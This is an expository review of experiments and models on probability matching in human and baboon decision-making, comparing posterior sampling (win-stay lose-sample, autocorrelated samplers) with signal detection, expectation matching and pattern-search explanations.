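Children in the block experiments had all the evidence before they guessed, but people often learn from evidence that arrives piece by piece. A learner who drew a new sample after every observation would have to work with a new posterior each time. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) described a method that needs fewer samples.

The learner holds one hypothesis at a time. After each new observation, it keeps the hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of that observation under the hypothesis. Otherwise, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior given all the evidence so far. The draw may produce the same hypothesis, whereas an older rule, win-stay, lose-shift, requires a change after a failure.

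Suppose red blocks activate a machine five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. One block has lost its coloured cover, and 18 people guess what colour it was, six choosing each colour. The block then activates the machine. On average, five people keep their guess of red, three keep green and one keeps blue. The other nine draw new guesses from the posterior, which is 5/9 red, 3/9 green and 1/9 blue, so on average five draw red, three green and one blue. The group now has an average of ten reds, six greens and two blues, in proportion to the posterior.

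The same holds for any set of hypotheses. Let P(h) be the posterior probability of hypothesis h before the new observation d, and suppose that this is also the share of people who hold h. Let Z be the sum of P(h) × P(d | h) over all the hypotheses, so that the updated posterior is P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / Z. A fraction Z of the people keep their hypothesis, and the rest draw again:

new share holding h = P(h) × P(d | h) + (1 − Z) × P(h | d)

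= Z × P(h | d) + (1 − Z) × P(h | d) = P(h | d)

If the first guesses are draws from the prior, the group therefore matches the posterior after every observation. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Sequential Algorithm for Approximating Bayesian Inference*, gave a more general proof, which also covers a version that needs even fewer draws. In that version, the learner keeps the current hypothesis with a probability equal to its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. In the example, everyone who guessed red would keep it, and about seven people would draw again instead of nine, but each learner would have to compare the likelihoods of all the hypotheses.

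In the 2014 model, an agent that samples at all draws at least one new sample for every decision. Here one sample can serve for several decisions, which reduces the computation per decision. The learner draws from the full posterior less often, but each draw is still as difficult.

A group's answers match the posterior whether its members use win-stay, lose-sample or draw independently each time, so only the sequence of one person's answers can distinguish the two methods. In a first experiment, people guessed how red and yellow blocks would light each other up, saw one pair of blocks touch, and guessed again. When the first guess fit what the person then saw, only 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults changed it, whereas independent sampling predicts changes 42% of the time for the children and 62% for the adults. Strictly, win-stay, lose-sample predicts no changes here, because those guesses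 made the observation certain.

The second experiment used the machine and the block without a cover. Sixty adults and 40 children guessed the block's colour before seeing it tested and again after each of four tests. The proportions choosing each colour correlated with the posterior at .76 for adults and .77 for children. The adults' sequences of guesses fitted win-stay, lose-sample far better than independent sampling (log-likelihoods of −215 against −251, where closer to zero is better), but the children's fitted independent sampling better (−197 against −217).

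Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that the repeated questions were again prompting children to change their answers. They repeated the experiment with 40 new children and a different experimenter for each test, who was introduced as never having seen the block. This time the children's guesses fitted win-stay, lose-sample better than independent sampling (−172 against −200). A social cue can evidently hide a tendency to keep one's answer, so a sequence of guesses that looks independent isn't good evidence of independent sampling.

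Another 20 adults saw the block activate the machine eight times in a row and then fail twice. By the fourth test, more than 90% were guessing red, and they kept guessing red through the failures. A learner who remembered only the last two tests would have switched, so this result supports the claim that people use all the evidence.

The results are weaker evidence that people sample at all. The competing models were independent sampling and versions of win-stay, lose-sample that used less of the evidence. No model tested whether people maximize but start from different beliefs, which would also make them tend to keep their answers. The adults in the second experiment also moved to the more likely colour faster than the posterior did. Bonawitz and her colleagues thought this might be because the adults assumed the experimenter was trying to teach them something, but people who took several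 samples each time would also move faster.

### One source or two

Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, looked for matching in a much more basic judgment. They showed 146 people flashes and played them bursts of noise, each lasting 35 milliseconds. On most trials a flash and a noise occurred together, each at one of five positions, and the participant marked where each had been. People locate flashes much more precisely than sounds, so the flash is a good guide to where the sound was if both came from one object, but no help if they came from two.

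Suppose that the flash is straight ahead. A participant's best estimate of the sound's position is 2° to the right if there was one source and 10° if there were two, and the posterior probability of one source is 30%. Wozny and his co-authors considered three strategies:

- Averaging weights the two estimates by their probabilities, giving 0.3 × 2° + 0.7 × 10° = 7.6°. This minimizes the average squared error.
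- Selection uses the likelier explanation, so the answer is always 10°.
- Matching picks an explanation with a chance equal to its probability, so the answer is 10° on 70% of such trials and 2° on the other 30%.

Someone who matches in this way acts on one sampled explanation, much as the category learners seemed to act on one sampled rule. One strategy fitted clearly better than the other two for 110 of the 146 participants. Of these 110, matching fitted best for 75%, averaging for 16% and selection for 9%. Among all 146, the shares were 64%, 18% and 18%.

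These are large majorities, but an earlier study of 19 people in a similar task had found answers consistent with averaging. The classification also depends on which strategies are compared. In the model, selection compares the probability of one source with a threshold of one half, while matching uses a new random threshold between 0 and 1 on every trial. The analysis would place someone whose threshold varied only moderately in whichever group fitted better. When Wozny and colleagues allowed each person a different fixed threshold for selection, matching still fitted 72% of people best.

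### Showing the same trial twice

According to signal detection theory, the standard account of such perceptual judgments, people answer inconsistently because their nervous systems add random noise to the evidence, and they choose whichever answer the noisy evidence favours. In posterior matching, the choice itself is random. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested between these accounts with the two-pass method, in which people complete a series of trials and then repeat exactly the same series, usually without knowing it.

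Their observers saw a faint black spot and a faint white spot, one after the other, against random visual noise, and reported the order. A computer can replay the same noise, so the evidence on the screen is identical on both showings.

Suppose the evidence on one trial gives an answer a posterior probability of p. A person who matches, and has no other source of noise, gives the same answer on both passes with probability p² + (1 − p)². Each answer is also correct with this probability. Over many trials, such a person therefore agrees with their own earlier answers as often as they are right, so 75% of the time if they are 75% correct and 58% if they are 58% correct. On the hardest trials, their two answers are like independent coin tosses. A maximizer with little internal noise can be just as unsure but still answer consistently, because the same slight lean in the evidence leads to the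 same answer.

Murray and his co-authors used signal detection theory to calculate how large a person's internal noise would have to be, relative to the noise on the screen, to produce that person's accuracy and consistency. For someone who matches, this ratio should rise from 0.93 to 1.89 as accuracy falls from 75% to 58%. Three graduate students with practice at perceptual tasks each completed almost 10,000 trials, and their ratios stayed roughly constant. When their accuracy was below 70%, they were more consistent than someone who matches would be.

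Matching also limits a person's efficiency, which is the square of the ratio of their sensitivity to that of an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the evidence. Sensitivity measures how well someone can tell the two signals apart. An ideal observer who is right on about 77% of trials would be right on only 69% after switching from maximizing to matching, and their efficiency would fall from 100% to 44%. However, Burgess and his co-authors had measured an efficiency of 83% (standard error 15 points) at 69% correct, in a task of detecting an increase in contrast. In a symmetry task, Barlow had found 50% efficiency at 60% correct, although matching permits at most 26% at that accuracy.

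Practice might explain these results, since Shanks and his co-authors had found that people match less as they gain experience. Murray and colleagues therefore analysed a shorter version of the experiment with 21 novices. If the novices were matching with no other noise, the noise ratio should be much higher on harder trials than on easier ones. The difference was smaller than predicted for 17 of the 21, a split so uneven that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But when the model also included internal noise as large as the noise on the screen, only 10 of the 21 fell below the prediction. The novices might have been matching with noisy perception, or not matching at all.

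In most of the two-pass experiments that Murray and his co-authors reviewed, the noise ratios were within a factor of two of what matching predicts. A person's overall level of inconsistency is therefore a poor test of matching, and researchers need to measure how it changes with task difficulty.

### Faint signals and ambiguous evidence

Murray and his co-authors suggested that whether people match may depend on what makes a task hard. Their task was hard because the spots were faint. In a study by Gifford and co-authors that favoured matching, people heard each tone clearly but had to assign it to one of two categories whose pitch ranges overlapped, so the same tone could belong to either.

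The block experiments fit this suggestion, because the children could see and count the blocks and still not know which one had fallen. The task with flashes and noises fits less well. Much of the ambiguity about whether a flash and a noise share a source arises because people are bad at hearing where a sound comes from.

The 2014 paper limited its claim differently, to choices and guesses about what is true. Reporting which spot came first is such a choice, and Vul and colleagues counted guesses about cued visual items among their evidence for sampling. The practised observers' results are therefore a problem for the claim that people usually act on one sample, unless it also excludes decisions about faint signals.

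Sampling could account for the observers' consistency if they drew many samples per trial, and more on the harder trials. Extra samples would make people both more consistent and more efficient, but when the posterior is close to even, a small fixed number still leaves the choice close to a coin toss. Each trial lasted at least two seconds. If a perceptual sample takes as little time as an imagined ball path in the experiment by Hamrick and her co-authors, drawing more than one sample would be the best strategy under the 2014 model.

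## Linked samples and rival explanations, 2016 to 2026

The 2014 model assumed that every sample is an exact, independent draw from the posterior. Drawing such samples would require a person to know, at least implicitly, how probable each hypothesis is, which sampling was supposed to make unnecessary. Since 2016, defenders of sampling have increasingly worked with samples that are easier to produce but depend on one another. Other psychologists argue that people match for reasons that have little to do with sampling.

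### Belief as a tendency to produce samples

A roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 7, although the number 1/38 isn't stored anywhere in the wheel. Icard (2016), in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, proposed that many everyday beliefs are like this. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described the strength of a belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. Icard instead described it as the tendency of the person's mental model to produce a given possibility. On this view, if you think a room probably contains a chair, most of the rooms your mind would produce have chairs.

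Icard's proposal helps answer an old objection, that nobody could store all the probabilities they would need. Learning that a room has a sink makes a stove more likely, learning that it has a lamp makes one less likely, and a list of such combinations would never end. Someone who can imagine rooms with sinks doesn't need the list, because they can see how often a stove appears in them. Icard didn't extend the proposal to every kind of probability. A government deciding how much to spend on energy research, for example, can write down its probabilities and calculate with them.

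Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, used the same idea to explain why people seem to reason well about physics and language but do badly on simple probability questions. In their account, the brain only produces samples, and a small set of samples can give answers that break the laws of probability. The brain does not need to represent or calculate probabilities, and is poorly suited to doing so.

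People judge the same category to be more probable when the question mentions a typical member, and less probable when it mentions an unusual one. This makes sense if the member mentioned sets the starting point for sampling and later samples stay near it. Independent samples have no starting point, so they can't explain the effect.

### How linked samples become a choice

Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, turned this idea into a detailed model of choices, response times and confidence. In their running example, a cloud of 24 dots appears briefly on a screen, and the participant has to say whether there were more than 25.

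The model starts with one hypothesis, say 23 dots, and then tries a nearby one, say 24. Under the simplest rule, it always moves if the new number is at least as probable as the old one. If the new number is half as probable, it moves half of the time, and otherwise it stays and records 23 as a sample again. The rule compares only two hypotheses at a time, so it doesn't need the whole posterior. In the long run it visits each number in proportion to its posterior probability, but successive samples tend to be close together. Zhu and colleagues use a more elaborate method that also makes occasional large jumps, though most of their predictions require only that successive samples be similar.

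Each sample then counts as one vote, regardless of its distance from 25. A sample of 27 is a vote for "more than 25" and a sample of 23 is a vote against. Both answers start with one vote, and the answer that was correct on the previous trial gets an extra vote. Sampling stops when one answer leads by a set number of votes, such as two. Each sample takes time, so decisions that need more samples take longer.

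The votes also determine confidence. If both answers start with one vote and the first two samples agree, the winner has three votes out of four, and confidence is 75%. If it takes 100 samples to reach a lead of two, the winner has 52 votes out of 102, and confidence is about 51%. This matches the evidence that people are more confident in decisions they reach quickly, as long as the instructions about speed stay the same.

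A simplified calculation shows how linked samples affect matching. Suppose one option has a posterior probability of 70%, both options start level, and the person stops sampling when one option leads by two. The first sample is drawn from the posterior. Each later sample has a fixed chance of repeating the previous one, and is otherwise a fresh draw.

| Chance of repeating the last sample | Chooses the likelier option | Choices of the likelier option that need only two samples | Choices of the other option that need only two samples |
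|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 58% | 58% |
| 50% | 73.6% | 81% | 74% |
| 80% | 70.6% | 93% | 88% |

Waiting until one option leads by two samples moves people well away from matching if the samples are independent, but hardly at all if they are strongly linked, because the second sample then mostly repeats the first. A person could therefore draw several samples for every decision, as people seemed to do in the experiment with the imagined ball paths, and still come close to matching. Vul and colleagues assumed independent samples when they inferred the number of samples from people's choices, so their method gives numbers that are too low if samples are linked.

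The last two columns of the table relate to how quickly people make errors. In difficult tasks, or when experimenters stress accuracy, errors are usually slower than correct answers. If samples were independent and both answers started with equal votes, there would be no difference. When samples are linked, runs of votes for the likelier answer last longer than runs for the other. This slows errors because the wrong answer is interrupted more often before it reaches the required lead. In easy tasks, or when experimenters stress speed, errors are usually faster than correct answers. The extra starting vote explains this, because some errors happen when the wrong answer starts ahead and needs only one more vote. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, only the full model produced both patterns. The simulations were meant to reproduce the general shape of many known results, not to fit any one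 task closely.

In the model, most of people's inconsistency comes from sampling, whereas in signal detection theory it comes from noisy senses. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people combined several visual cues and saw the same trials more than once. After the researchers allowed for noise in the senses and in responding, about two thirds of the remaining departures from the best Bayesian answer were random, and the rest were consistent mistakes. A later study of visual search found that noise in the senses mattered more when viewing time was short. This fits the suggestion by Murray and his co-authors that faint signals and ambiguous evidence make people inconsistent for different reasons.

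### Predicting a die

One simple explanation of matching involves no beliefs about probability at all. In win-stay, lose-shift, a person repeats a guess that was right and switches after one that was wrong. With two options, this amounts to always guessing whatever happened last. If green comes up 70% of the time, the person guesses green 70% of the time. (Win-stay, lose-sample, from the experiments with children, is a different rule.)

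*Modelling probability matching as a Bayesian sampling process* (Tsvetkov, Yan and Sanborn, 2024) tested the sampling explanation with a six-sided die that had four sides of one colour and two of another. The same people predicted a series of rolls with feedback, predicted a series without feedback, and made up sequences of rolls in their heads. Feedback had no effect on the next response, whereas people using win-stay, lose-shift would always repeat a correct prediction and always switch after a wrong one. The responses also depended on earlier responses in ways that win-stay, lose-shift doesn't predict.

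On the first trial of every task, people chose the more likely colour unusually often. Win-stay, lose-shift makes no prediction for a first trial, because there is no earlier outcome to respond to. The result is also a problem for the 2014 account, because one independent sample from the posterior should produce the more likely colour two thirds of the time on every trial, including the first. Tsvetkov and colleagues consider the excess consistent with their sampling model, in which people simulate a sequence of outcomes. A linked sampler could produce it by starting from the most probable outcome and moving to others from there, but that starting point is an extra assumption that needs its own support.

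These results are much stronger evidence against win-stay, lose-shift than for sampling. Someone who plans to say one colour about four times in six would also ignore feedback, and might well begin with the more common colour. The study is a short conference abstract that gives no percentages or sample size, so it is hard to tell how large the excess was.

### Typing out imagined outcomes

If people decide by imagining outcomes, researchers could ask them to report what they imagine. Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, which reports two online experiments with 52 and 51 participants. Each participant saw eight pairs of gambles, such as a certain £2 against a 99% chance of £1 and a 1% chance of £101. They spent two minutes per pair typing outcomes as if playing each gamble repeatedly, producing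 about 25 outcomes per gamble, and then chose the gamble they would rather play.

Across all their responses, people typed rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough. If they had followed the stated probabilities, a 10-point rise in an outcome's probability would have raised its share of the responses by 10 points. Instead, the share rose by 8 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. This bias disappeared in the first response to each gamble, where the rises were 11.0 and 9.3 points, neither reliably different from 10.

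First responses favoured the likelier option too much in the die task, but roughly matched the probabilities in the gambles, as a single fair sample would. Both findings could be right, since the tasks differ in many ways and some of the gambles had more than two outcomes. But a model that always starts from the most probable outcome would have trouble explaining the gamble results.

People also immediately repeated an answer less often than they would have if their responses were independent. The repeat rates were 57.0% in the first experiment and 54.0% in the second, compared with the 62.9% and 60.0% expected from how often they used each outcome. When a gamble had more than two outcomes and people changed their answer, they tended to move to a similar amount of money.

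Linked samples predict moves to similar amounts, but the simplest version often stays where it is, so it also predicts frequent repeats, which people avoid. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to combine the two behaviours, using a sampler that tends to keep moving in the same direction and so visits neighbours without lingering. It is less clear how this would work for a die with two colours, because with only two options there is no direction to continue in.

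Spicer and colleagues detected no effect of an outcome's value on how often people typed it. By their estimate, an outcome would have to be worth more than £10,000 to change its share of responses by one percentage point. This counts against the proposal that people oversample extreme outcomes, at least for modest sums. The largest prize was £256, and participants knew they would receive only a fraction of any winnings, so we can't infer much about disasters from these experiments.

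Choices tended to follow what people had typed. A statistical model using the stated probabilities correctly predicted 66.9% of choices in the first experiment and 77.5% in the second. Adding the typed outcomes to the model raised these figures to 72.1% and 80.4%. The gains are small, but they suggest that the typed outcomes carried some information about how people decided.

Typing may also have changed the decisions. In the second experiment, people chose both before and after typing, and they took more risks afterwards. The share choosing the gamble with a 1% chance of £101 rose from 52.2% to 69.6%. Typing £101 several times could make that prize seem more likely than it is. The experiment had no control group that made the choices twice without typing, but people who did this in an earlier study showed no such shift.

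Typed outcomes might differ from silent samples for several reasons. Two minutes is far longer than the 10 seconds or so that people usually take over such a choice, so an ordinary decision may depend only on the first few samples, where the bias toward rare outcomes is weakest. People who know their answers will be read may try to show the full range of outcomes, and so include rare ones and avoid repeats. They may also try to look random, and most people underestimate how many repeats random sequences contain. Spicer and colleagues cite one reassuring comparison, in which people produced similar patterns whether they were told to be random or to report whatever came to mind. But people given the second instruction were still reporting their samples, and nobody can observe silent samples to check whether they show the same patterns.

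### Copying the expected proportions

The main rival explanation to sampling is expectation matching, which Rubinstein's card-guessing students seemed to show. In *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, Koehler and James (2014) argue that people asked to guess the colour of each roll of a die instead work out how many of each colour to expect, then match their guesses to those numbers. They add that guessing the likelier colour every time may never occur to people.

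If this is right, people should match less when they don't think of the guesses as a set. James and Koehler tested this in 2011. Some participants predicted ten plays of the same game, and others predicted one play of each of ten different games, which used devices such as a die, a wheel of fortune and a bingo cage. In every game one outcome had a 70% chance.

| | Exactly matched | Always chose the likelier outcome |
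|---|---|---|
| One game, ten times | 38% | 44% |
| Ten different games | 3% | 70% |

Independent sampling doesn't explain either row well. If everyone drew one sample per guess, about 27% of people would choose the likelier outcome exactly seven times, and only 3% would choose it all ten times, whichever version they played. Drawing more independent samples per guess can't raise the first figure, because 27% is the most that ten independent guesses with a fixed probability can produce. Linked samples that avoid repeats could make totals of seven more common, but they wouldn't explain why most people maximized as soon as the games looked different. A defender of sampling would have to say that people thought much harder about ten games with the same odds than about one.

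Koehler and James had people predict 20 draws from a bag of marbles. Some guessed one marble at a time, and others only said how many times they wanted to guess each colour. Both groups matched equally often, even though people who gave totals didn't need to sample an outcome for each draw.

In a similar game with coins under coloured cups, over 40% of the people who had matched later picked maximizing as the strategy that would earn more when they saw the two side by side. In 2007, Kogler and Kühberger found that describing Rubinstein's card problem as a test of statistical ability and advising people to reconsider their answers raised the rate of maximizing from 15% to 43%. This increase fits a sampling account, because careful people may draw more samples, but it also fits expectation matching, because they may notice a better strategy.

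Evidence from distraction supports both explanations less well. People who are busy with a second task should match more if matching is the easy, intuitive response, or if distraction makes them take fewer samples. But one experiment found that a second task reduced matching, and another found no effect. Koehler and James suggest that matching is easy to think of but hard to carry out, because people must keep track of how often they have guessed each colour. That would reconcile expectation matching with these results, but they knew of no experiment that had tested it.

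Many people also don't realize that maximizing pays better. In three online experiments from 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo described a game played with a spinner that had seven green sections and three purple ones. Participants advised a fictional player on ten guesses, each worth a quarter if correct, and estimated how many quarters different strategies would win on average. Maximizing wins an average of 7 quarters and matching wins 5.8. In the first experiment, people who had recommended matching expected almost the same from both strategies, 5.87 quarters from matching and 5.98 from maximizing. Those who had recommended maximizing expected 5.18 from matching and 6.86 from maximizing.

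The effort of thinking could explain this, since working out how well each strategy does takes some effort and people with nothing at stake may not bother. This differs from the effort in the 2014 model, which comes from drawing samples to find out which option is more likely. Here everyone could see that green was more likely, and maximizing may even have been the easier option. In the first experiment, people clicked a colour for each of the ten guesses, and 45% maximized. In the second, they typed how many of each colour to choose, and only 19% maximized. The researchers suspected that some of the first group had simply clicked down one side of the screen, which would mean they maximized because it took less effort.

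The third experiment is even harder to explain by the effort of thinking. Some participants gave advice, estimated the winnings, and then advised a second player. Among those who had first recommended matching, people who ranked the strategies correctly were more likely to switch to maximizing than people who didn't. But most of those who ranked them correctly still recommended matching. They had already worked out the right answer, so the effort of thinking can't be what stopped them from using it. Perhaps they never connected their estimates to the advice, or felt that a sensible set of guesses should resemble the spinner's proportions.

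All this work used tasks that state the odds and ask for a series of guesses. It provides little evidence about people learning category rules, or about the children who guessed the colour of a fallen block only once.

### Harder tasks and baboons

If matching were a basic feature of how minds handle uncertainty, we might expect it in other primates and in more complicated tasks. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) gave adults and Guinea baboons very similar tasks in which one shape paid off 70% of the time. With two shapes to choose from, 5 of 20 people were maximizing by the last 60 of 240 trials. With three shapes, 12 of 20 people were maximizing by then, and the other two shapes each paid off 15% of the time. The results were similar when new participants did twice as many trials, with 13 of 39 people maximizing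 in the two-shape task and 26 of 39 in the three-shape task.

A person who acts on one sample should choose the best shape 70% of the time in both versions. Taking the most common of three samples, with ties broken at random, raises this to 78% with two shapes and 82% with three shapes. That difference is far too small to account for the results.

The baboons all ended up maximizing in both versions when a wrong choice earned them nothing. When the experimenters let them correct each error and still collect the food, only 2 of 13 maximized, and most repeatedly chose the same place on the screen. Baboons evidently save effort when errors matter little. The same change made no difference to people, even though it removed the monetary cost of their errors. A theory in which people weigh the consequences of errors against the effort of thinking should predict some change, unless the extra time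 that corrections took was enough to keep people trying.

Saldana and colleagues think people match because they look for patterns in a random sequence, and that they give up sooner when a third option makes the search harder. Pattern search can't be the only reason, since people also matched in the marble experiment, which had no sequence to search. It may still matter when people learn from feedback. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 adults and estimated that 85% of them searched for patterns, but that this search reduced performance by only 6%, compared with 19% for trying out options to learn more about them and 13% for giving too much weight to recent outcomes.
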